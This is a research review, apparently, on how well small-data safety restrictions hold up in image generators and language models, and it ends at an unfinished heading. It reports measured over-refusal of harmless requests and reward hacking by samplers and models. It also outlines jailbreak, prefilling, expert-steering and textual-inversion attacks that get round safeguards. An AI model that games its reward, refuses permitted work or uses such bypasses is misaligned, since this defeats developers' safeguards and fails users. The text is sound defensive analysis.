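*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) measured the effect on social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against a religious group. The starting labels included 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and the software had to find hatred of other religions. Labeling the comments with the least certain predictions produced a classifier that caught 2% of the hate speech against the other groups, worse than labeling at random. Discriminative active learning, which picks the comments least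 like those already labeled, raised the figure to 55%. On an easier task with news articles, almost every selection rule recovered the missing group.

So the choice of rule matters most when the content is hard to recognize, which is probably the normal situation for safety restrictions. Even with the better rule, at least four in five of the comments the classifier flagged were false alarms. In an image generator, that rate would cause a lot of over-blocking.

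### What guidance does to the odds

Censored sampling aims for the distribution *p*(*x*) × *r*(*x*)^*ω*, where *p* is the original generator, *r* the reward model's rating and *ω* the guidance weight. Under this formula, the total weight of the unwanted images is their original share times the average of *r*^*ω* over them. The same goes for the wanted images. Dividing one by the other gives

new odds = old odds × (average of *r*^*ω* over unwanted images) / (average of *r*^*ω* over wanted images)

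The restriction multiplies the odds of an unwanted output by a fixed factor, so the final odds depend on the starting odds. With the 25-fold cut in the Stable Diffusion task, a prompt that makes 95% of images unwanted would still make 43% unwanted, because the odds would fall from 19 to about 0.77.

| Task | Cut in the odds | Unwanted share if it started at 95% | Images for an even chance of one failure at the measured rate |
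|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 32-fold | 37% | 165 |
| Watermarks on churches | 17-fold | 53% | 91 |
| Faces with fish | 216-fold | 8% | 69 |
| Broken bedrooms | 10-fold | 65% | 51 |
| Stray text in Stable Diffusion | 25-fold | 43% | 56 |

The face restriction is by far the strongest because it cut the rate from 68.6% to 1.0%. Its strength doesn't show in the final rate alone, which is no better than the others' and similar to that of the much weaker bedroom restriction.

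A 25-fold cut would result if the reward model rated 96% of unwanted images near 0 and mistook the other 4% for wanted ones. Stronger guidance wouldn't remove that 4%, since a rating of 1 stays 1 at any power, and it would suppress some wanted images. The Stable Diffusion sampler multiplied five ratings together and raised the product to the power *ω* = 4, so a harmless picture that all five models rated 0.9 kept only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its original weight.

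The factor also depends on which unwanted images a prompt produces, and an attacker chooses the prompt. If the reward model mistakes half of a prompt's unwanted images for wanted ones, the factor is about 2 instead of 25, and a starting share of 95% unwanted images falls only to 90%. If it mistakes all of them, guidance has no effect. The attacker can find such prompts without seeing the reward model, by using each image that gets through to decide what to try next.

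All this assumes that the sampler follows the formula exactly, but it only approximates it. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, analyze guidance toward *p*(*x*) × exp(*λ* × reward), which is the same target if the reward is log *r* and *λ* is *ω*. Exact guidance would average over every finished picture that a half-finished one could still become. Practical samplers use a few guesses, and the Stable Diffusion experiment used a single predicted picture.

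Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that this shortcut causes two kinds of error in simple cases. Within a cluster of similar images, the sampler pushes too hard, so the results bunch up around whatever scores best. Between distant clusters, it may not push at all. In their example, a generator produces two clusters equally often, and the reward puts a flat penalty on one of them. As the penalty grew, exact guidance would leave almost no images in the penalized cluster. The practical version leaves half the images there, however many guesses it uses, because a flat penalty has no slope.

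This is a worst case for censored sampling, since log *r* usually keeps some slope where ratings are low. But an explicit prompt could well put the generator in a region where every nearby image is unwanted, and then the real cut would be smaller than 25-fold. Overshooting within a cluster has the opposite effect, so the 43% figure is only an illustration. Generating several images and keeping the best-rated one helps with distant clusters, which is a reason to combine guidance with a filter on the finished image. In the two-cluster example, at least one of four tries lands in the right cluster 94% of the time.

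### Over-optimized reward models

The sampler can exploit the reward model's mistakes even without an attacker, because it changes each picture in whatever direction raises the rating. If a change that exploits a mistake would raise the rating more than removing the unwanted content, guidance will sometimes make that change instead. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization.

Reward hacking is easy to produce in image generators. When Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1 with a reward for blueness, a fox lost its orange fur. A reward for brightness in one corner removed the welder the prompt had asked for. In an example from *MIRA* (2025), the prompt asked for a picture of a fly, and optimizing an aesthetic score produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. Reward models become unreliable on images unlike their training data, and guidance tends to produce such images.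 *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) describes the same problem in generated molecules, which received inflated scores but were often unrealistic.

The standard measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. As they selected answers more and more aggressively by the small model's score, true quality first rose and then fell. For selection among *n* answers, they fitted

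true gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and becomes a loss beyond twice that. More training data improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance.

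Censored sampling plainly learned something from a few hundred labels, although that threshold, taken at face value, would rule this out. The tasks are very different, because Gao and colleagues' models had to judge the general quality of answers to all sorts of instructions, whereas detecting a watermark means recognizing one visible thing.

A newer result ties the safe amount of optimization to the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed. The predicted dependence on *M* closely fitted their experiments, which ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, *K* should be about log(*pM*), where *p* is the fraction of possible outputs relevant to a given prompt. With a larger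 *K*, optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Removing every unwanted image and leaving the rest alone takes a divergence of −log(wanted share), which is 0.27 when 23.7% of images are unwanted and 3.0 when 95% are. With 300 comparisons, log(*pM*) is 5.7 if *p* is 1, but only 2.7 if *p* is one in twenty. The theory is about ranking independent outputs with normally distributed quality, so it gives at best a rough sense of scale for yes-or-no labels on images. It still suggests that a few hundred labels can easily support a restriction on ordinary prompts but may be too few for prompts that ask for the unwanted content.

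Censored sampling's ensemble of five reward models is a partial defense. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of language reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members make similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain why in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the members of an ensemble but leaves the errors they share. If the errors of five members have an average correlation of 0.5, the ensemble is equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent models. Shared errors don't show up as disagreement between members, so finding them requires an outside check, such as more human labels.

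Multiplying ratings is the same as adding their logarithms, so the argument also applies to censored sampling. All five members in the Stable Diffusion task shared 100 unwanted images and a pretrained network, so any kind of unwanted image missing from those 100 was missing from every member's labeled examples.

### Retries and the size of a test

A user can keep trying with new random seeds, which takes no skill. At the Stable Diffusion task's failure rate of 1.24% per image, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% at 56 images and 95% at 240. At the hypothetical 43% rate, it reaches 94% at five images. A failure rate of about 1% only delays someone who needs a single forbidden picture. It is much more useful to an ordinary user who doesn't want to come across such content.

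Showing that a restriction works takes more labels than teaching it. If a person checks 500 images and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%, because a generator with that rate passes such a test 5% of the time. By the same standard, the upper limit on the rate after *n* images with no failures is about 3/*n*, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images with no failures. Yoon and colleagues' 1.24% failure rate comes from five sets of 500 images, or about 31 failures. If the sets share one underlying rate, it probably lies between 0.8% and 1.8%.

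A test can also come back clean despite a gap in the labels. If the Stable Diffusion restriction did nothing about the variety that makes up 1% of unwanted images, that variety would appear in about 0.3% of the restricted output, and a 500-image test would contain no examples of it about one time in five.

These bounds also apply only to the prompts in the test. Five hundred clean images from "A photo of a human" don't show how the model will respond to a prompt that someone writes next week to get around the restriction. No number of random samples can fix this, because attackers choose their prompts deliberately.

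### Why a few labels might be enough

The coverage calculation assumes that the reward model can recognize a variety only if the labels include an example of it. But a network already trained on millions of pictures may represent nudity, or text, as a single feature that covers varieties nobody labeled. The labels then only have to identify that feature.

Six hundred yes-or-no verdicts contain at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes. They were enough to suppress most stray text in Stable Diffusion, but 75 bytes is far too little to describe what writing looks like in a photograph. Nearly all of that knowledge must have come from the pictures and from pretraining.

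The theory of few-shot learning, or learning from a handful of examples, makes this more precise. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a model that first learns *k* useful features from many related tasks and then learns a new task from *n* labels. In the linear case, the part of the error that comes from the new labels shrinks as *k*/*n*. Without the shared features, it would depend on the full size of the input, which is about 150,000 numbers for a small color photograph. The proof assumes that the old and new tasks share a good set of features. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proves that better pretrained models need fewer labels for the new task.

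Experiments on language models suggest the same. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how long a program must be to make an existing model do a task well. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. They didn't test safety restrictions.

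The most direct evidence for images comes from *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026). Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues left a pretrained image network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using class names and a few labeled pictures. Across eleven standard datasets, accuracy was 87.1% with one picture per class and 91.4% with sixteen. The same classifier on features from an older CLIP network reached 71.1% and 81.4%, so the newer network was more accurate with one picture per class than the older one was with sixteen. Yoon and colleagues used ResNet18, which is much older than either, so a developer repeating their work today could expect better results from the same labels.

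Even theoretical work on the risks of over-optimization suggests that a small number of labels has some value. Under the upper bound of Aouad and colleagues, going from 300 comparisons to 30,000 raises the achievable gain by only 31%, provided that all the comparisons are relevant to the prompt.

### The assumption that decides between the two cases

The optimistic case holds only if the feature that separates unwanted from wanted images in the labeled examples also separates them under prompts that nobody labeled. If it does, the reward model gives low ratings even to kinds of unwanted images missing from the labels, so gaps in the labels matter little. If the reward model has instead learned a feature that merely accompanied the unwanted content in the labeled examples, each gap can let unwanted images through.

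High accuracy on familiar data doesn't show which of these possibilities is true. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small classifiers reading a language model's internal activations detected harmful content with F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks, but it leaves adversarial robustness to future work. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested similar classifiers in *False Sense of Security*. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on familiar collections of requests, but recognized between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections.

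Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. Rewording the requests removed most of the false alarms, so the classifiers had largely learned how harmful requests in those collections were phrased.

This is strong evidence against trusting a familiar test set, but censored sampling avoids one cause of the problem. Wang and colleagues' harmful and harmless requests came from different collections with different styles, which gave the classifiers a shortcut. Yoon and colleagues' wanted and unwanted images mostly came from the same generator under the same conditions. Other shortcuts remain possible. In the watermark task, faint white lines also became rarer, although nobody had labeled them, because they usually appeared with the logo. A reward model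 could rely on a feature like the lines instead of the logo and do well until a prompt produced one without the other.

The assumption is more plausible for a logo or a face than for a category like "harmful", which people apply to many things that look nothing alike. Someone could easily test it by training a reward model on images from one set of prompts and checking how it rates unwanted images from a very different set.

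Even with that check passed, cutting the share of unwanted images from 95% to 1% would require a 1,900-fold reduction in the odds, so the reward model could mistake only about one unwanted image in 1,900 for a wanted one. Showing that it is this accurate would require testing it on more than 5,000 unwanted images without a single mistake.

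## Language models trained on a few hundred safety examples

Researchers have tested small amounts of safety training more thoroughly in language models than in image generators. Several studies separately measure how a model handles plain harmful requests, which ask directly for something dangerous, and jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around the model's restrictions.

An image label is a yes-or-no judgment of a finished picture, whereas a safety example for a language model is usually a request paired with a reply to imitate, most often a refusal. The reply contains much more information than a yes or no, and another model has often written it, so the number of safety examples is not equivalent to a number of human labels.

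### How many examples are enough

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's early open model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples were based on harmful requests from a collection in which hired workers had tried to provoke bad replies. GPT-3.5 rephrased the requests as instructions and wrote safe replies, which the researchers reviewed.

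A model trained without safety examples gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. With 100 safety examples, harmfulness scores from two automatic judges began to fall, and with 500 to 1,000 they fell substantially. Performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But the model trained on 2,000 safety examples refused or mishandled more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds in a garden.

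The form of the safety examples also mattered. Models whose examples were phrased as questions ("How do I...") obeyed harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models whose examples were phrased as instructions, even though the underlying requests were the same. Bianchi and colleagues tested only plain requests and expected expert attackers to find jailbreaks.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared data sizes on newer models and included jailbreak prompts. Its training sets included WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples based on jailbreak tactics from real users' logs, and TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 model-generated examples that also cover jailbreak tactics. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The unsafe rates come from the S-Eval benchmark, and the last column averages five tests of over-blocking.

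| Training set | Examples | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.1% | 27.6% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 12.6% | 24.8% | 28.5% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 3.9% | 13.4% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 40.4% |
| Li and colleagues' own set | 2,400 | 16.3% | 26.2% | 15.9% |

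Using about a hundred times as much WildJailbreak data made only a modest difference, while replacing the small WildJailbreak sample with an equally small one from TRIDENT-Edge halved failures under jailbreak prompts. At this scale, the choice of examples matters more than their number. Half the examples in Li and colleagues' set are harmless requests that look harmful. Training on this set greatly reduced over-blocking, but the resulting model was about as unsafe as the one trained on the small WildJailbreak sample.

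### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that uses a small set of human labels to calibrate an automatic grader. The method breaks the judgment of a reply into true-or-false propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticizes the user". The grader, a large language model given written instructions and examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then specify which combinations are desirable for each type of request. For example, an apology and a refusal are right when the user asks for criminal advice but wrong when the question is harmless.

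The score for a reply is

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons that involve no unsafe requests. Each *φ* is a probability based on the grader's answers, and each *w* is a fitted weight. Each type of request has only 18 to 23 such terms.

To fit the weights, the team had a model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair of replies, the fitting procedure minimizes

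max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply)

This penalty disappears once the better reply scores at least one point higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write replies that earn a high total reward.

Before training the chatbot, researchers marked the propositions as true or false for 518 model-written replies and adjusted the grader's instructions until its answers agreed well with theirs. The largest grader reached 93.6% accuracy and the next largest 74.8%. The grader then helped check the synthetic replies and scored the chatbot's replies to safety-related prompts throughout training, so nearly all of the safety signal came from a model.

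The figure of 518 somewhat understates the human work, because each type of request had 13 to 18 relevant propositions. If the researchers judged only those, they gave about 7,600 yes-or-no answers.

Human evaluators compared three chatbots of roughly GPT-4's size. The one trained only for helpfulness produced disallowed content in 6.4% of replies and wrongly refused 1.9% of acceptable requests. For the one trained with rule-based rewards, these rates were 2.7% and 3.0%. The third, trained on conventional human ratings of safety, produced no disallowed content but wrongly refused 15.3% of acceptable requests. Rule-based rewards therefore gave a better balance between avoiding disallowed content and answering acceptable requests.

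The team also cut the conventional human data to 518 replies, the closest this literature comes to directly testing a small number of labels. Training a smaller chatbot on them reduced unsafe replies from 15.1% to 5.1% but increased wrongful refusals from 4.4% to 28.5%. Rule-based rewards gave 5.5% unsafe replies and 6.3% wrongful refusals. (These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped for these rows, as they appear to be.) A few hundred ordinary labels were enough to make the model cautious but not to teach it which requests were safe to answer. The comparison is rough because different people labeled the two sets.

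Mu and colleagues tested their models on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot users. An independent safety classifier flagged 14.3% of replies from the helpful-only model, 4.8% from the model trained with rule-based rewards, and 1.2% from the model trained with the full human data. Their main experiments didn't include a separate jailbreak test.

### Fifty and seven hundred examples

More recent work has focused on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training a chatbot to reason about mathematics or code can weaken refusals it learned earlier. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that the written reasoning often contains a statement that the request is harmful, followed by an excuse for answering it, such as that the user may be a security professional.

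They studied s1.1-7B, a Qwen chatbot fine-tuned on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. They repeated that fine-tuning with 50 safety examples mixed in, each containing reasoning about a harmful request under a written policy, and also ran the experiment on a Llama model. A GPT-5 judge scored the answers on a five-point harmfulness scale, and any score above the lowest counted as a successful attack.

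| Model | Plain harmful requests | Adaptive attack | Request reworded in the past tense | Prefilling | WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, before | 80.2% | 85.4% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| s1.1-7B, after | 4.9% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Llama, before | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama, after | 8.1% | 16.7% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 24.6% |

An adaptive attacker uses the target model's responses to tailor the prompt to it. Rewording and ready-made WildJailbreak prompts require no knowledge of the model. Prefilling means writing the beginning of the model's reply, so the attacker needs the weights or a service that allows prefilling. All the rates in the table are shares of answers, so a user who can try repeatedly would have a better chance of success than these rates.

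These are large improvements for 50 examples, particularly since all 50 used plain requests. But on s1.1-7B, jailbreaks still succeeded about three to four times as often as plain requests. More examples of the same kind barely helped. With the full set of 1,000, the Llama figures were 7.8% on plain requests and 21.4% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training should include adversarial prompts.

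Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained on data that did include them. Their starting point was a small classifier that reads a model's internal state at each point in its reasoning and estimates whether it will refuse. In poorly protected models, this refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

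They chose training examples by the size of the drop. For each of 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, they subtracted the final score from the earlier plateau, and they kept the 700 with the largest difference. They tested two reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models on its R1 model's output.

| Model | Safety examples | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Jailbreak prompts, before | Jailbreak prompts, after |
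|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama 8B | 700 | 32.0% | 5.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 40,000 | 32.0% | 2.5% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 700 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 38.0% | 6.0% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 40,000 | 31.2% | 1.0% | 38.0% | 1.0% |

Yin and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for the overall reduction, but the models trained on 700 examples still failed two to six times as often as those trained on the full set. The jailbreak prompts also came from the same collection as the training examples, so the 6% figures probably understate the failure rate against unfamiliar attacks. The main comparison does not include a random sample of 700 examples, so it is hard to say how much the selection method contributed.

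Even fewer examples can work. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, report that ten examples are enough to activate effective refusals in s1.1-7B. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a single safety example to repair models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and it makes little difference which model wrote the safety example.

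One example can't teach a model what is dangerous, so it must be reactivating something the model had already learned. The Qwen chatbot from which s1.1-7B was built had prior safety training. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the Qwen chatbot answered safely 97.0% and 94.6% of the time on two sets of mostly plain requests, but only 56.8% of the time on WildJailbreak. A handful of examples may therefore restore the old refusals along with their weaknesses.

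A model can also score well on several safety benchmarks and fail often on another. After training on one curated safety set, s1.1-7B gave safe answers 97% to 100% of the time on three benchmarks. On a fourth, BeaverTails, it produced harmful content for 40.0% of requests, down from 55.1% before training. BeaverTails used a different automatic judge, which may explain part of the difference.

### Human judgments and model-made examples

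Of these methods, only Rule Based Rewards has a reasonably clear count of the human safety judgments used in training. In the others, models wrote, chose or graded much of the material.

| Study | Headline number | Human contribution | Model contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 examples | Workers wrote the original questions, and researchers reviewed the replies | GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote the replies |
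| Mu and colleagues | 518 labeled replies | Researchers judged the propositions for each reply | Models wrote about 27,000 replies and graded the chatbot during training |
| Yong and Bach | 50 examples | Written safety policies guided the examples | GPT-4o scores determined which examples entered the 1,000-example source set |
| Yin and colleagues | 700 examples | Real users devised the original jailbreak tactics | A classifier trained on 256 examples ranked the pool of 40,000 |
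| Li and colleagues | 2,400 examples | No new labels reported | Gemini rewrote and judged half of the examples, with a safety classifier as a filter |

The models that did this work had learned about safety from much more data. GPT-3.5 could write a sensible refusal because OpenAI had already trained it with human feedback, and the filter that Li and colleagues used had also been through large-scale safety training. Human labeling can take a lot of work. BeaverTails, for example, contains 334,000 question-and-answer pairs that people labeled for safety.

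The methods are still just as useful to a developer who can use the same models. But "50 examples restored refusals" is not evidence that 50 human judgments would have done so. The best evidence on that question is the run with 518 human-rated replies, which is much less encouraging because of its 28.5% rate of wrongful refusals.

### Whether the training is only shallow

A common criticism is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, credit this claim to earlier work by Qi and colleagues and state it in terms of probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time. Safety training makes a refusal much more likely in the opening tokens, but after some early position,

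*P*(next token | text so far), after safety training ≈ the same probability before safety training

If the claim is right, a reply that doesn't open with a refusal continues much as it would have without the safety training.

Fang and colleagues tested a prefilling attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has conventional safety training. When they supplied the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful reply, the attack succeeded 81.5%, 78.8% and 68.5% of the time, respectively. On a separate set of plain harmful requests, the model produced prohibited content only 4.2% of the time. Differences between the two sets are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

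The weakness doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of using little data, because a few hundred examples can teach a model to recover in the middle of a reply if they include such recoveries. For one component of their defense, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful reply and a refusal. Half the time, they started the reply with up to 100 tokens of the harmful text and trained the model to refuse from there. Harmless examples helped preserve its other abilities. Prefilling then succeeded 0.6% of the time at all three lengths, and the success rates of five other kinds of jailbreak fell from between 7% and 23% to between 0% and 6.6%.

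After training on the 50 examples, the success rate of prefilling fell from 92.1% to 14.6%, although none of the safety examples contained a prefilled reply. This is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, because prefilling should have remained about as effective if the examples had changed only the opening words. The reasoning in the examples may have made the difference. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that teaching a model just an opening phrase about safety left an average harm rate of 11.5%, compared with 4.5% when the model was trained, on the same prompts, on complete refusals with reasoning it had written itself.

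The refusal cliff is a failure at the step from reasoning to answer. The models that Yin and colleagues studied detected harm through most of their reasoning, not only in a few tokens, but still failed at this step. The researchers traced the failure to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

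Training can also be superficial in other ways. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They fine-tuned all the weights of one such model, OLMoE, on jailbreak prompts paired with refusals. The model then gave harmless replies to at least 99% of prompts from each of three jailbreak methods. When they made it use the experts it would have chosen before fine-tuning, the share fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the improvement had come from sending harmful requests to different experts, and fine-tuning had only partly repaired the experts that produced harmful replies.

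Liang and colleagues built a white-box attack that searches for text that, when appended to a request, steers it away from the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against the fully fine-tuned model and 12% of the time against a model in which they had deliberately repaired the responsible experts.

The same study shows why jailbreak tests should also measure over-blocking. Full fine-tuning on a single attack, which disguises the text of a request, also stopped nearly all prompts from two unrelated attacks, but the model then refused 72% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive. After the targeted repair, trained on the same attack, the model refused 12% of those requests, but the other two attacks still worked about 80% of the time.

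### What carries over to image generators

Adding attacks to the training examples probably helps in both fields. Censored sampling could do this through its existing labeling rounds.

Developers of image restrictions should also expect their models to block some harmless pictures, and should collect labels for harmless pictures that resemble restricted ones, such as medical illustrations. The average image quality scores that most image papers report would barely change if a model refused or distorted such pictures, just as standard benchmark scores barely changed for Bianchi and colleagues' over-cautious model.

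Rule-based rewards look fairly easy to adapt to images. A vision-language model could answer specific questions about a picture, such as whether it shows exposed genitals or a medical setting, and a few hundred human labels could calibrate its answers. The limiting factor would be the model's accuracy. Kil and colleagues' vision-language judge was far from perfect, although its task was harder than answering one narrow question.

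The results with one, ten or 50 examples are much less relevant, because those experiments mostly restored refusals that a chatbot had already learned. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has no comparable behavior in its weights to restore, since its built-in protection is a separate filter. Bianchi and colleagues' experiment is a better parallel, and it needed 500 to 1,000 examples for a substantial effect on plain requests. An image generator also has no natural way to refuse. It has to produce some picture, so the restriction must determine what replaces the forbidden content.

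The shallow-training problem doesn't directly apply to censored sampling either, because guidance acts at every denoising step and there are no opening words to bypass. The nearest equivalent to prefilling is to start from an unwanted picture with some noise added, as ordinary image-editing tools do. Guidance would still push away from the unwanted content, but over fewer steps and from a much worse starting point. The published tests of censored sampling all start from pure noise, so they don't show whether it would still prevent unwanted images in this case.

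## Attacks on image models with erased concepts

Concept erasure is the usual way to build a restriction into an image generator's weights, and Human Feedback Inversion uses it to remove the concept it has learned from labels. Researchers have attacked erased generators since 2023, so there is much better evidence on their robustness than on that of censored sampling. Most erasure methods work well when a prompt names the erased concept, but much worse against an attacker who can search for other inputs that produce it. The methods that resist such searches tend to damage harmless output.

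### How the methods erase a concept

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, 2023) trains the generator against its own prediction for the concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, write its goal as

erased(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) / *p*(concept | *x*)^*η*

Here *p*(*x*) is how likely the original generator is to produce the image *x*, *p*(concept | *x*) is how strongly it associates that image with the concept's name, and *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Censored sampling's target has the same form, with the reward model's rating in place of 1/*p*(concept | *x*). ESD uses the generator's learned association between the name and images instead of human verdicts.

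By Bayes' rule, the direction in which *p*(concept | *x*) rises fastest is the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. ESD therefore minimizes

‖ new estimate with the concept − [old empty estimate − *η* × (old estimate with the concept − old empty estimate)] ‖²

The old estimates come from a frozen copy of the original generator. The bracketed term is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so the trained generator moves away from the concept whenever the prompt includes it. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the other layers.

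UCE (Unified Concept Editing) needs no training. In each cross-attention layer, matrices convert text vectors into the information that the image receives. UCE replaces each original matrix *W*₀ with the matrix *W* that minimizes

sum over erased concepts of ‖*Wc* − *v*‖² + sum over kept concepts of ‖*Wc* − *W*₀*c*‖²

where *c* is a concept's text vector and *v* is the original output for a harmless substitute, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Matrix algebra gives the exact minimum in one step. But the edit directly covers only the vectors on the list. RECE, a successor to UCE, looks for a text vector that still brings the concept back after the edit, erases that one too, and repeats.

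Adversarial training applies the same idea to ESD-style fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn searches for a prompt *c*\* that makes the partly erased generator behave as the original did when asked for the concept. In the notation of Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, *c*\* minimizes

‖ new estimate with *c* − old estimate with the concept ‖²

The next training step erases *c*\* instead of the concept's plain name. Receler also trains against adversarial prompts, but puts the restriction in small modules added to the network. STEREO first collects strong adversarial prompts, then erases the concept in a single robust round of fine-tuning.

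The main human input to these methods is a word or short phrase naming the concept to erase, and none of them uses human judgments of images. UCE also needs a substitute and a list of concepts to keep, and AdvUnlearn needs ordinary prompts to preserve the generator's other abilities.

### Learned word vectors

Pham and colleagues attacked seven erasure methods, which to their knowledge were all those available for Stable Diffusion in September 2023. Their attacker knows the erasure method and has the erased model's weights, a few pictures of the concept from an image search, and a fair amount of computing power. The attacker may not change the weights, and instead uses textual inversion to learn a word vector from the pictures. Human Feedback Inversion uses the same technique to define what it removes.

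| Erased concepts | Detected in the original model's images | Detected after erasure, concept named | Detected after erasure, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 77.9% | 9.89% | 57.94% |
| Two celebrities | 90.9% | 8.15% | 67.13% |

The figures after erasure are averages over the seven methods, based on 500 images per object or celebrity, scored by an automatic classifier. An attacker who has found the vector for an object would usually need to generate only two or three images to get one that shows the object. Results varied widely around the averages. After UCE erased the French horn, the learned vector raised detection from 0.4% to 99.4%. With a method called Forget-Me-Not, detection stayed at 0% for two of the ten objects.

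A learned vector could describe a picture so fully that the model needs no prior knowledge of the concept. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two generators of handwritten digits, one of them without any examples of one digit. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. This supports their conclusion that the erased models still contained the concepts, although it does not rule out that the vector supplied part of the result.

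The attack also produces a vector rather than text, so nobody can type its output into the prompt box of a hosted service. The attack is therefore mainly a threat to generators that people can download.

The hardest of the seven methods to defeat was SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion), which changes the sampling process and leaves the weights alone. At each step, it computes

noise estimate = empty + *μ* × (prompted − empty − safety term)

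where *μ* is the guidance weight. The safety term depends on how far the prompt's prediction is from the prediction for the unwanted concept, and also on the safety terms of earlier steps. Ordinary textual inversion failed against it. To get through, the attacker has to account for a whole chain of steps, which takes a lot of memory, so Pham and colleagues used only a sample of the steps.

That was enough against most SLD settings. At medium strength, erased objects reappeared in 79.5% of images, the highest rate for any of the seven methods. Only the strongest setting, SLD-Max, held up well, but it can completely change the content of a picture.

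SLD is the method in this experiment most similar to censored sampling, since both push the image at every denoising step. The comparison is loose because SLD's push comes from a text description, while censored sampling's comes from a rating of the image. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker who can compute through a guidance term can optimize an input against it.

### Inputs other than text

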